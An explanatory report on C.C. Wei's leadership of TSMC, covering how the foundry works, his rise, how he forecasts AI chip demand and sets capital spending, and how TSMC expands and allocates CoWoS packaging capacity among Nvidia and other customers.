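# C.C. Wei's leadership of TSMC and AI chip demand

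## C.C. Wei's career and what TSMC does

C.C. Wei is the chairman and chief executive of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips for artificial intelligence. An electrical engineer by training, he joined TSMC in 1998 and became chief executive in June 2018 and chairman in June 2024. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies, such as Nvidia and Apple. New chip factories, or fabs, and new manufacturing methods take years to prepare, so the projects Wei and his board approve in one year limit how many AI chips anyone can buy several years later.

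### How a foundry works

TSMC opened in 1987 with a promise never to compete with its customers. It designs no chips and sells none under its own name. The promise matters commercially because customers must hand their most valuable designs to a factory that also serves their rivals. It also created an opportunity for "fabless" firms, which design chips but own no factories. According to its annual report for 2025, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers that year. Companies headquartered in North America provided 75% of its revenue.

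A chip begins as a customer's design, drawn to the rules of one TSMC node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Recent nodes run from N5 through N3 (also called 3-nanometer) and N2 (2-nanometer) to A14, which is still in development. Because each node has its own design rules, a customer must rework a finished design to move it to another foundry, or even to TSMC's next node.

When the design is final, TSMC makes a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Its machines then use light to print those patterns onto a wafer, a silicon disc on which many chips are made at once, and build up transistors and wiring layer by layer over months. TSMC sells most of its output by the wafer. A 12-inch wafer can hold hundreds of phone processors but only dozens of the largest AI processors, and some of those will be defective. The share of chips that work is called the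 yield, and for a large, expensive chip, a few percentage points of yield are worth a great deal of money. After testing, the wafer is cut into separate chips. Each chip is then packaged, which means mounting it on a base that connects it to power and to the rest of the machine.

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models, and it strains both ends of this process. In its annual report, TSMC uses the term for both AI GPUs, the general-purpose type that Nvidia sells, and AI ASICs, which are designed for the workloads of a particular company, such as Google.

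Customers need new nodes largely to get more computing from the same amount of electricity. On the July 2026 earnings call, Wei said A14 will run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and will fit close to 20% more circuitry into a given area. A customer can take the gain as speed or as saved power, but not both in full. In a data center with a fixed power supply, a 25% saving lets the same electricity run a third more processors at the same speed. Phone makers also want the saving, for battery life, but they don't need to power large numbers of chips in one building.

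Packaging matters because even a fast processor sits idle until its data arrives. The numbers that make up an AI model are stored in memory chips, which other companies make in separate factories using different methods, so the two kinds of chip have to be joined after manufacture. Wiring them across an ordinary circuit board is too slow and wastes energy. Advanced packaging joins several chips closely enough that they work as one. TSMC's main method for accelerators, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places processors and memory side by side on a connecting layer. An accelerator therefore needs both wafer and packaging capacity, and a shortage of either delays the finished product.

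### Wei's training and rise

Wei entered what is now National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (NYCU) in Taiwan in 1971 and earned his bachelor's and master's degrees there. He completed a doctorate in electrical engineering at Yale in 1985. He chose Yale partly to work with Professor Tso-Ping Ma, according to Yale Daily News' *Taiwan Semiconductor CEO C.C. Wei speaks at the Yale Science Building* (2023). His first jobs were in research and development. TSMC's *Executives* page lists Texas Instruments first, then STMicroelectronics, where he managed the development of logic chips and SRAM, a fast kind of memory. He then became head of technology at Chartered Semiconductor in Singapore, a foundry that competed with TSMC.

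Accounts of Wei's first decade at TSMC differ slightly. In a speech in NYCU's *Acknowledging Excellence* (2024), he recalled running the Mainstream Technology Business, the group for older kinds of chip, from his arrival in 1998. TSMC's *Board Structure* dates that job to 2008 and 2009, after seven years in fab and operations posts and three as senior vice president of operations. TSMC's dates are probably right. In both accounts, he worked close to production. NYCU credits him with leading the team that improved the yield of TSMC's 0.13-micron copper process in 2003, which gave the company an edge over its rivals.

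In 2009 Wei became head of business development, the department that deals with customers and the market. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said at the NYCU ceremony that Wei had led 12,000 people in the fabs and willingly took over a team of 60 or 70. Chang called him the chief executive with the most comprehensive preparation. Wei's career supports that description, though a founder would be expected to praise his successor at a ceremony honoring him. By 2012 Wei had developed chip processes, run factories, and worked with the customers whose orders filled them. A foundry's chief executive relies on that experience with customers when one asks for more capacity than it may turn out to need.

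### From two leaders to one

Chang prepared his succession slowly. In March 2012, the board made Wei one of three co-chief operating officers, with Mark Liu from operations and Shang-yi Chiang from research (TSMC, 2012). The three were to rotate through one another's departments over 18 months, according to *Chang to Remain 'Ultimate Authority' at TSMC* (Electronics360, 2013). Chiang retired in October 2013, and the following month the board appointed Liu and Wei presidents and co-chief executives. They would perform the duties that the chairman gave them, and the finance and legal departments would continue reporting to him (TSMC, 2013). Chang had told analysts a few weeks earlier that under Taiwanese law "the chairman is always the ultimate authority."

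In October 2017, Chang announced that he would retire the following June and leave TSMC under what TSMC (2017) called "dual leadership", with Liu as chairman and Wei as chief executive. Lisa Wang of the *Taipei Times* reported that Wei would answer directly to the board, not to Liu. Chang thought their temperaments suited each other because Wei was good at making smart decisions and Liu reflected on every issue. Lu (2017) reported in *Morris Chang of TSMC to Retire in June, 2018* that Chang said the board would decide if the two disagreed. The board elected both men on June 5, 2018, and also made Wei vice chairman.

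The arrangement lasted six years, until Liu retired after the shareholders' meeting of June 4, 2024. TSMC (2024) announced the same day that the new board had unanimously elected Wei chairman and chief executive. Chang had also held both posts for much of the company's history. TSMC explains in its annual report that, because its industry moves quickly, having one person in both posts should align the board with management and speed up decisions.

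Until 2024, TSMC had a separate chairman and chief executive, each with his own standing, and the board could rule on disagreements between them. Wei now holds both roles, so he proposes the company's plans and also leads the board that approves them, including spending on new factories and equipment. TSMC cites the board's make-up as the safeguard. Seven of the ten directors are independent, and Wei is the only director with a management job. This is a formal safeguard, but outsiders cannot see how often the independent directors push back.

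On February 29, 2024, the board split the work below Wei between two executive vice presidents, appointing them co-chief operating officers, a post Wei had held twelve years earlier. Y.P. Chyn, who joined TSMC in its founding year, manages all its fabs in Taiwan and abroad. Y.J. Mii, who joined in 1994, runs research and development and led the work on every major node from 16-nanometer to 3-nanometer. Under the structure TSMC (2024) set out, Wei directly oversees human resources, finance, legal affairs and corporate planning, which plans the company's resources. Every other organization reports to Chyn or Mii.

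BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the two appointments as the arrival of a new generation of leaders. Wei is in his early seventies, and his current term on the board ends in June 2027.

### The business Wei took over and the one he runs

TSMC's revenue was NT$977 billion in 2017, the last full year before Wei became chief executive, according to the accounts shareholders approved at the meeting where he took office (TSMC, 2018). *TSMC Reports December 2025 YoY Revenue Up 20.4%* (insideHPC, 2026) gives the revenue for 2025, and Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's national news agency, reported that year's profit.

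| Year | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Net profit (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 977 | 343 |
| 2023 | 2,162 | 839 |
| 2025 | 3,809 | about 1,720 |

TSMC's annual revenue nearly quadrupled from 2017 to 2025. It grew by about 14% a year until 2023, faster than the 5 to 10% that Chang had forecast when he announced his retirement. It then grew by about 33% a year over the next two years, which accounted for well over half of the total increase. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC took in NT$1.49 trillion, about 50% more than in all of 2017.

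Most of TSMC's recent growth comes from what it calls high-performance computing (HPC). In 2025, HPC supplied 58% of revenue and smartphones 29%. HPC brought in about NT$2.2 trillion that year, slightly more than the whole company did in 2023. By the second quarter of 2026, HPC's share had reached 66%. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that HPC's share was 68% in the third quarter and that smartphones' share had fallen to 21%.

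The 68% of TSMC's revenue that comes from HPC is an upper limit on the share from AI chips in data centers, because HPC also includes chips for personal computers, tablets, game consoles, ordinary servers and mobile base stations. The trend within HPC is clearer than AI's exact share of it. TSMC names AI servers as the most important reason for HPC's growth in 2025, and it expected sales of personal computers to fall in 2026.

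TSMC has long presented its spread of markets as protection, since a weak year for phones might be a good one for cars, and steady demand keeps expensive fabs full. That protection is weaker now that one category supplies two-thirds of revenue, a risk that the growth figures don't show. Revenue is also more concentrated in the newest nodes, with technologies of 7 nanometers and below bringing in 79% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 69% in 2024.

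### Earnings calls and how to read them

Most of what the public knows about Wei's thinking comes from earnings calls, the quarterly conferences where TSMC presents its results to investors. LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript for July 16, 2026, follows the usual order. Jeff Su, the head of investor relations, opens with a legal warning that statements about the future carry risks and that actual results may differ materially. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, reviews the quarter and gives guidance, the company's forecast of its revenue and margins for the next quarter. Huang and Wei then read prepared messages, and eleven analysts from banks and research firms ask questions.

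The prepared remarks are more precise than the answers to questions. Colleagues and lawyers can review every word in advance, so a changed phrase from one quarter to the next is usually significant. The answers are looser and often more informative. When asked about the timetable for new investment in Arizona, Wei asked himself, "How many fabs?" and replied, "Many." He then gave a number, probably four or more. Huang was more guarded when Sunny Lin of UBS asked for a spending forecast for the next three years. He said he had no number to share and gave only a comparison with the past three.

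Wei is often dry in public, and he is funnier than most people in his position. "I like to manage the machine because it doesn't protest," he told students at Yale in 2023, adding that people were far harder. He repeatedly made the room laugh at the three-hour shareholders' meeting in June 2026, according to TechNews' *台積電股東常會 3 小時，魏哲家金句連發重點一次看* (2026). His jokes can also make it easy to miss that he hasn't answered a question. On some subjects he refuses outright, as he did at Yale when he would not discuss the tension between the United States and China.

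He also has a personal stake in how investors see TSMC. His pay for 2025 was NT$2.42 billion, of which less than 1% was salary. Nearly all the rest was bonuses and profit sharing, which rise and fall with the company's results. At the end of February 2026 he held 7.2 million TSMC shares. At the dividend Huang announced for the year, NT$24 a share, they will pay him about NT$173 million, ten times his salary. His statements may still be true, but this stake makes his frequent assurances, such as "our conviction is very high", weak evidence by themselves. A chief executive who has just raised spending would also be expected to express confidence.

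Dated forecasts are more useful because anyone can check them later. In July 2026 Huang forecast third-quarter revenue of US$44.6 billion to US$45.8 billion. Actual revenue was US$46.7 billion, above the top of the range, while the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of production) was within its forecast range at 66.4%. Quotations also need some care, because TSMC added a bracketed passage of financial results to the July transcript after the call, and the transcribers misheard some words. At one point Wei appears to praise the strength of the "makeup trend", but he almost certainly said "megatrend", his usual word for AI.

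## How Wei judges AI demand and sets TSMC's spending

Every year Wei decides how much to spend on fabs that will make few chips for another two or three years. The 2026 budget is $60 billion to $64 billion, about twice what TSMC spent in 2024. Building too little would leave customers short of chips and give them a reason to try a competitor, while building too much would leave TSMC with idle fabs, which cost nearly as much to own as busy ones. Wei said of his judgment, "Might not be correct, but we did carefully," according to LSEG's transcript of the July 2026 call.

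### From customers' forecasts to a budget

TSMC gets its first forecasts from the chip designers that buy its wafers. It now starts working with these customers at least two to three years in advance, so it knows their product plans as well as their orders, according to the transcript of its January 15, 2026 earnings call (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It also hears from its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies that install the finished accelerators in data centers. By January 2026, these companies were asking TSMC directly for capacity.

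TSMC calls this the bottom-up view of demand, and compares it with a top-down estimate based on the growth of AI as a whole. Wei has said little about how the top-down estimate works. In January, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked how many gigawatts of data centers the company's AI forecast assumed, and how much growth in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Wei replied that he had lost track of the tokens and wanted to know how much money TSMC could make from each gigawatt.

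He then discounts what customers have told him. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," he said in July, after insisting that he believed every one of them. Suppose a cloud company plans to buy a million accelerators, and two chip designers each expect to win 70% of the order. TSMC would receive honest forecasts totaling 1.4 million accelerators. Shortages make the problem worse, because a customer that expects to get only part of its request has a reason to ask for more. Wei gave a kinder explanation, that chief executives are aggressive because that is their job. He did not say how much he discounts the forecasts.

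But competition pushes Wei to add capacity. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested in July that a long shortage was bad for a market leader, and Wei acknowledged that he considers competitors whenever he plans.

TSMC also checks whether buyers can use the chips. A chip stored in a warehouse still counts as a sale, but the buyer may order fewer later. In January, much of Wei's evidence about electricity came from a cloud company. The company said it had begun planning its power supply five or six years earlier and told him to worry about silicon instead. TSMC had also looked at the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, which Wei described as "so far, so good." By July, TSMC was tracking the progress of data-center buildings and their racks.

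By October, TSMC had also sent its own teams to check construction and power at data centers in the United States, with good results, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's call with a translated transcript. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on the same call, adds that TSMC considers cloud companies' spending plans and finances.

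Sending people to inspect data centers is better than asking the buyers, but there is some reason to doubt the encouraging result. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), a Russian report on the inspections, cites news from June that builders had started work on only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026. Outsiders can't reconcile the two findings without knowing which sites TSMC's teams visited.

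Huang announces the resulting capital budget in January and may revise it during the year. In 2026, 70 to 80% of it goes to advanced nodes, about 10% to specialty technologies, and the remaining 10 to 20% to packaging, testing, masks and other items. The split is loose because TSMC moves money toward whatever is holding up production. Wei said in July that testing machines had unexpectedly run short, so TSMC needed to spend more on them.

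### What the forecasts imply

TSMC gives its long-term forecasts as compound annual growth rates, meaning the constant yearly rate that would take a figure from its first value to its last.

| Date of forecast | Yearly growth in AI chip revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | about 50% | the next five years |
| January 2025 | mid-40s % | 2024–2029 |
| January 2026 | mid-to-high 50s % | 2024–2029 |
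| July 2026 | "stronger", with no number | not stated |

The 50% and mid-40s growth forecasts covered different chips and started from different years, so the lower figure was not a downgrade. The older forecast covered "server AI processors", a group that included some CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. In January 2025 TSMC switched to AI accelerators, which it defined as AI GPUs, AI ASICs and the controllers for high-bandwidth memory. It also began counting from 2024, when this revenue had already more than tripled, and slower growth from that much larger base can still mean more chips.

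By contrast, the two forecasts for 2024 to 2029 can be compared directly. AI accelerators brought in close to a mid-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2024, or roughly $13 billion. The January 2025 forecast of 45% annual growth would multiply that about 6.4 times, to about $83 billion in 2029. The January 2026 forecast of 55 to 58% would multiply it nine- to tenfold, to between $116 billion and $128 billion. The implied 2029 revenue from these chips therefore rose by at least $33 billion in twelve months.

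When Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked for an update in July, Wei replied with "not a number, but it's stronger and stronger and stronger," explaining that the figure kept rising. That may be true, but investors can't check it without a number. Chan also asked about the CPUs that AI agents need, and Wei did not say whether the growth he described included them.

The forecasts for 2026 are more precise. Focus Taiwan reported the latest change in *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

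| Earnings call | Revenue growth in 2026, in US dollars | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
| October 2026 | about 44% | $60–64 billion |

TSMC's revenue is already ahead of its long-term forecast. In January the company forecast that total revenue would grow by close to 25% a year for five years from 2024, when it was about $90 billion. At that rate, revenue would reach about $141 billion in 2026 and $275 billion in 2029. Revenue reached $122 billion in 2025, and growth of 44% in 2026 would bring it to about $176 billion, a quarter more than the forecast implies for that year. It would then need to grow only 16% a year to reach $275 billion in 2029.

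Wei's remarks in July suggest that the January plan is out of date. If it were still current, it would imply that he expects a sharp slowdown after 2026. When Haas Liu of Bank of America asked him for a new growth figure, Wei promised only that the next few years would be "a very good business for TSMC."

Capital spending has also risen quickly, from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, but it was about 33% of revenue in both years. The midpoint of the 2026 budget would be about 35%. By this measure, Wei is spending more mostly because TSMC has grown.

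TSMC also gets less capacity for its money than it used to. Huang said in January that capacity for a thousand N2 wafers a month costs substantially more to build than the same capacity for N3, and that A14 will cost more again. In July Wei named rising machine prices as the second reason for raising the budget, after demand, so part of the increase covers higher prices and doesn't add chips.

TSMC is likely to increase its spending further. It spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025, and Huang said in January that the total for the next three years would be "significantly higher." In July he changed this to "even more significantly higher." He has given no figure for 2027, but 张 reports that analysts surveyed by Bloomberg estimate $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

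### Why new spending adds few chips before 2028

A new fab takes two to three years to build. Wei told analysts in January that the 2026 budget would therefore contribute "almost none" of that year's output and only a little in 2027. Its main effect will come in 2028 and 2029, when he hopes the gap between supply and demand will narrow. A new node takes longer, because engineers must develop the process and customers must design products for it. Wei estimates that A14 will take five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production.

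The same delay helps explain the present shortage. TSMC spent about $30 billion in each of 2023 and 2024, and that spending paid for much of the new capacity it can use in 2026, so a larger budget this year cannot increase that capacity.

Until the new fabs open, Wei has to get more output from existing ones. TSMC does this partly by running its machines more productively and partly by moving work between nodes. N7, N5 and N3 fabs can support one another to some extent, and in Taiwan TSMC is converting N5 machines to make N3 wafers. Conversion is quicker than building a fab, but each converted machine stops making N5 wafers, so the net gain in output is smaller than the increase in N3 wafers.

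Sales by node are consistent with this shift. N3 rose from 24% of wafer revenue in 2025 to 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while N5 fell from 36% to 28%. These shares don't measure the conversion directly, since prices and the arrival of N2 also affect them. Total revenue grew so fast that N5 revenue probably still rose in dollars.

Wei is also building new fabs for N3, which is unusual. 张 reports his explanation in October that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once the node has reached its target. N3 entered volume production at the end of 2022, and most customers would ordinarily be preparing to leave it by the time a new fab opened. In July Wei nevertheless described plans for three more N3 fabs, and in October he added a fourth:

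- Tainan, in southern Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2027
- Arizona, in the third quarter of 2027
- a second new fab in Tainan, in the first half of 2028
- Japan, in 2028

Customers may move to N2 faster than Wei expects and leave these N3 fabs underused. Some evidence supports him, though. Sunny Lin of UBS pointed out in January that a TSMC node used to reach its highest revenue in its second or third year of mass production, whereas recent nodes still earn more in their fourth or fifth. Wei said second and third waves of customers now follow the first. If N3 follows that pattern, a fab that opens in 2027 or 2028 could still have several good years. The conversion of N5 machines suggests that TSMC might also adapt some N3 equipment for newer nodes later.

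N2 capacity is growing faster. In July, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs reminded Wei of a chart from TSMC's technology symposium that showed N2 capacity rising by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. "Now is bigger," Wei replied. According to 박, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. That figure includes older nodes, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap gives a sense of how far TSMC has departed from its usual rate of expansion.

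Even so, ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) reported that Wei said in October that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply." Accounts differ on whether he expects the shortage to get worse. 박 reports a forecast that supply will be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 reports that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. ServerNews also found no direct answer. 郑's more cautious account is probably closer to what he meant.

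### The bubble objection

This planning depends on cloud companies still wanting the chips when the fabs open. In January Hariharan raised investors' fear that AI was a bubble. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei replied. He said that investing $52 billion to $56 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure," and that he had spent much of the previous three or four months questioning customers and all the cloud companies.

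The cloud companies satisfied Wei by showing him evidence that AI was helping their businesses and financial returns. One said AI was attracting more customers to its social media. He also checked their finances and concluded that "they are very rich." He had further evidence from TSMC's own fabs, where AI had improved productivity by 1 or 2%.

The cloud companies were asking Wei for capacity when they showed him their evidence, so they had good reason to pick their best results, and nobody outside those meetings can examine what he saw. TSMC also bears more of the risk, because a cloud company can cut future orders after TSMC has already paid for the fab. The productivity gain is better evidence because TSMC can measure it directly. On 2025 revenue, 1 or 2% more output would be worth roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year. But a benefit to one unusually well-run manufacturer can't show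 that the world's data centers will repay their cost.

TSMC's sales cannot settle the question either. Its revenue in October 2026 was a record NT$586.9 billion, up 59.7% from a year earlier. Sean (2026), in *TSMC's record October*, points out that chipmakers are paid when goods ship, but buyers earn nothing from the chips until their data halls have power. Chip sales could therefore keep booming for some time after the investment behind them stopped making sense.

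By October investors increasingly doubted that AI companies could keep spending so much on infrastructure. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*, reported that TSMC's shares fell despite strong third-quarter results. 박 attributed the wider fall in Asian chip shares to calls for slower AI development, worries about returns and financing, and fear that higher interest rates would make it harder to raise money. TSMC responded that it saw no sign of weaker demand, and that demand exceeded supply even after considering its customers' finances.

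The cloud companies have large, profitable businesses outside AI, and a company can borrow for a sound investment, so these doubts don't mean they are about to run out of money. But Wei's reassurance in January rested partly on their wealth, and lenders can force buyers that depend on borrowing to slow down even if those buyers still believe in AI.

TSMC has some protection against a collapse in orders. At the end of September it held cash and securities worth about $126 billion, roughly two years of spending at the 2026 rate. It has also stayed out of the circular deals in which chip companies finance the buyers of their chips. Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked in July whether TSMC would make such investments, and Wei said so far it did not. A collapse would still hurt TSMC badly, but the company would not also lose money on loans to the same customers.

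Wei does not promise uninterrupted growth. Asked in January whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, he said, "I do not know," and then that AI looked "endless." In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but added, "Whether in between there's a dip or not, I'm not very sure." A dip in 2027 might do little more than shorten the queue for TSMC's chips, but one in 2028 or 2029 would come as the fabs he is paying for now are opening.

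He can still slow some of them down. He said in July that the schedule for new investment in Arizona depends on the market. Machines account for most of the cost of an advanced fab, so TSMC can finish a building and delay most of the spending by waiting to install them.

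## Packaging capacity, Nvidia and the other AI customers

New fabs alone cannot end the shortage of AI chips, because TSMC also has to package the accelerators. In July 2026 Wei said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth," according to LSEG. He has to divide packaging capacity among competing customers, and he has chosen not to sell it to the highest bidder.

### How CoWoS works

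In CoWoS packaging, TSMC places finished processors on a thin connecting layer, the interposer, next to high-bandwidth memory, which companies such as SK Hynix make by stacking memory chips. Tiny solder bumps join the processors and memory to the interposer, whose wiring is much finer than a circuit board's, so data can move between them along thousands of short paths at once. TSMC assembles many of these units on one wafer-sized layer, cuts them apart, and mounts each on a substrate, the larger base of the package. A fault at this stage can waste working processors and memory.

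The size of the package limits how powerful an accelerator can be. Lithography machines print chips through a mask, or reticle, and can expose an area of only about 26 by 33 millimeters at once, so an ordinary processor can't be larger than that. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators already use two processors of nearly the maximum size, with eight stacks of memory. Adding more of either requires a bigger package, and the industry measures package size in multiples of the reticle's exposure area.

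张 reports that in October 2026 Wei said TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the size of the reticle, which he thought no other company could do. TSMC is developing two larger sizes. The areas below are calculated from the reticle size.

| Package size | Approximate area | Status | Most that a 12-inch wafer could hold, by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reticles | 43 cm² | in production | 16 |
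| 9 reticles | 77 cm² | in development | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 120 cm² | in development | 5 |

The real numbers are lower, because rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer. Larger packages therefore use up packaging capacity quickly. If TSMC doubled the number of wafers it packaged while its customers doubled the size of their packages, it would produce no more accelerators than before, though each would be more powerful.

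To reduce the wasted space, TSMC is developing CoPoS ("chip on panel on substrate"), which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel and should cost less. On an April 2026 call, Wei said TSMC was building a pilot line and expected production a couple of years later (TSMC, 2026). In July he estimated that the work needed about another year to mature. Big packages also tend to warp because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. Wei admitted in April that mechanical stress was a tough problem for an electrical engineer like him, but said "the harder the better" because difficult engineering favors TSMC.

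### The expansion since 2023

When demand for accelerators jumped in 2023, TSMC had enough wafers but too little CoWoS packaging capacity. Wei has been trying to close that gap ever since.

| Earnings call | Plan for CoWoS capacity | When Wei expected relief | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | roughly double | toward the end of 2024 | capacity more than doubled, but the shortage continued |
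| July 2024 | at least double again in 2025 | perhaps 2026 | the shortage continued in 2026 |
| October 2025 | a further increase in 2026, with no figure | no date | packaging was limiting customers by July 2026 |
| January 2026 | no figure | 2028–29, for TSMC's capacity as a whole | too early to know |

Wei's forecasts of supply were much more accurate than his forecasts of demand. In October 2024 he said capacity had more than doubled in a year, would probably double again, and still wasn't enough. That fourfold increase would have been plenty for the demand he expected in 2023.

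Wei has also become less specific. In October 2025, when Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked about the next year's expansion, Wei said he would probably give the real number in 2026, according to TSMC's transcript. He did not give one on the January call.

TSMC does not publish its monthly CoWoS output, so the figures in the press come from analysts, who typically estimate about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 70,000 to 80,000 at the end of 2025. These estimates fit Wei's account but only weakly confirm it, because analysts use his statements to make them.

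Revenue is a better check. According to TSMC, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said in January that advanced packaging had brought in about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and that he expected a low-teens percentage in 2026. That is roughly $7 billion in 2024, $12 billion in 2025 and perhaps $20 billion in 2026. The total includes methods other than CoWoS, so it isn't enough to confirm each doubling, but packaging revenue has clearly grown much faster than TSMC's revenue as a whole.

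Packaging, testing and mask making together account for 10 to 20% of TSMC's capital spending, or about $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026. Their share used to be 10% or less. In July, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked how much went to packaging alone, but Wei would not break down the figure.

TSMC has also looked for buildings to reuse. In August 2024 it bought a former display factory in southern Taiwan from Innolux. In January 2026 Taiwanese media reported that TSMC would convert old fabs to packaging. Wei confirmed that he was reducing old capacity but did not say what would replace it. In April he said TSMC would wind down two of its oldest fabs and use the space to support "leading-edge applications." TSMC also sends some work to outside packaging companies.

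### Nvidia

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conducts some of his dealings with Wei in public, often jokingly. In June 2024, on the day Wei became chairman, he told reporters he had complained to Huang that Nvidia's products were very expensive, and that TSMC wanted to show its value too. Huang soon said he would support a price increase. This was fairly easy for him to support because the wafer makes up a small part of an accelerator's price. Nvidia loses far more when it can't get a chip than when it pays more for one, and a general increase would hurt rivals with thinner margins more than Nvidia.

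Since then Huang has mostly asked for volume. He visited TSMC's sports day in November 2025, where Wei said Huang had asked for wafers and that the number was confidential. In January 2026, after a dinner with suppliers in Taipei, Huang said TSMC would have to work very hard that year because he needed a lot of wafers.

Nvidia also influences what TSMC develops. On the October 2025 call, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked Wei about a major customer's remark that Moore's Law was dead. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Huang has often declared it finished. Wei did not name Huang, but he said the customer now cared about the performance of the whole system, so TSMC was working with "his people" on both chips and packaging. If Huang is right, slower progress in transistors makes packaging, which TSMC also sells, more valuable.

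TSMC's annual reports don't name its largest customers, but they list the revenue share of each customer that provides at least 10%. Two customers met that threshold in both 2023, at 25% and 11%, and 2024, at 22% and 12%. Analysts take the larger to be Apple and the smaller to be Nvidia. The 12% figure is plausible for Nvidia because AI accelerators from all designers brought in a slightly larger share of revenue in 2024. In 2025, AI accelerators provided a high-teens percentage of revenue, or $20 billion to $24 billion. Huang said in January 2026 that Nvidia had become TSMC's largest customer.

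### The other customers and how TSMC divides capacity

Apple competes with Nvidia for wafers more than for CoWoS, because its phone processors need the newest nodes but not large packages. AMD competes for both because it sells accelerators as well as CPUs. In 2025 it announced that one of its server CPUs would be the first high-performance computing product on N2.

Broadcom helps cloud companies turn their own designs into chips that TSMC can make, most notably Google's accelerators, so some of Google's demand reaches TSMC as orders from Broadcom. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also have their own accelerators. TSMC makes chips for nearly all the competing companies, so it usually still gets work from a cloud company that replaces Nvidia's accelerators with its own. But the switch changes which customers need capacity, and TSMC must decide how much to give each one.

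Wei said in April that TSMC did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites." In July he said TSMC worked with customers to balance its supply of wafers among CPUs, GPUs and XPUs, a common name for custom accelerators. An AI server needs CPUs to direct its accelerators, so giving every available wafer to GPUs could leave servers unfinished.

TSMC has published no formula beyond that. Morgan Stanley estimated in July 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of the industry's CoWoS wafers in 2026, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. This split could be fair if it follows the size and timing of firm orders, but it would still be hard on a small chip designer that came late with a good product. Outsiders can't test Wei's claim without knowing what each customer asked for.

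### Why Wei doesn't charge more

In most markets, a shortage raises prices until some buyers give up. TSMC's prices have risen, but not nearly enough for that to happen, so it has to ration capacity.

Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, described its pricing policy in January as "strategic, not opportunistic." Each new node costs customers more than the last. Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20% in each of two consecutive years, partly because customers were moving to more expensive nodes. Wei called this a tough question and passed it to Huang, who said that higher prices had only just covered inflation in TSMC's costs. Huang credited the growth in profitability to fuller fabs and better productivity. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* reported that by October Wei was saying prices varied with the place of production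 as well as the technology. That gives TSMC a way to recover some of the higher cost of its foreign fabs.

Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers could not survive it. "I don't want to squeeze them out from the market," he said. He also wants them to trust TSMC. A foundry that exploited a shortage would give every customer a reason to design its next product for another foundry.

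Memory makers' margins show how much TSMC may be giving up by not charging more. Wei said he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin, then reversed the digits and said he would be happy with 68%. TSMC had just reported 67.7%. To reach 86% with the same costs, it would have to charge about 2.3 times as much. Wei is therefore showing real restraint on pricing, but TSMC's margin is already well above its long-term target of 56% or higher.

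Reports of the June 2026 shareholders' meeting disagreed on whether Wei had signaled price increases. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quoted him at length on shortages and competition but did not mention prices. His remarks on earnings calls are a more reliable guide to pricing. In April he said TSMC did not change its prices "dramatically," and in July he ruled out sudden jumps. Both statements are consistent with steady increases, and TSMC has said that new nodes will cost more.

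### Concentration and competitors

Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research suggested in July that TSMC depended on its five largest customers more than at any time in its history. Wei replied that this did not concern him, that he was happy to see customers grow, and that AI had brought in many new players. These new players make TSMC less vulnerable to the failure of any one chip designer, but they offer less protection against a general cut in AI spending, because most of them sell to the same cloud companies.

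Wei is more careful about Intel than about Samsung. At a news conference after the June shareholders' meeting, he recalled that TSMC's South Korean competitor had set a goal 20 years ago of catching up within ten years, and called that goal "totally a pipe dream." But Samsung has won some important business. In April, Charles Shi of Needham pointed out that Samsung made Nvidia's new LPU, an AI processor that Nvidia gained through an acquisition. Wei answered that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next generation.

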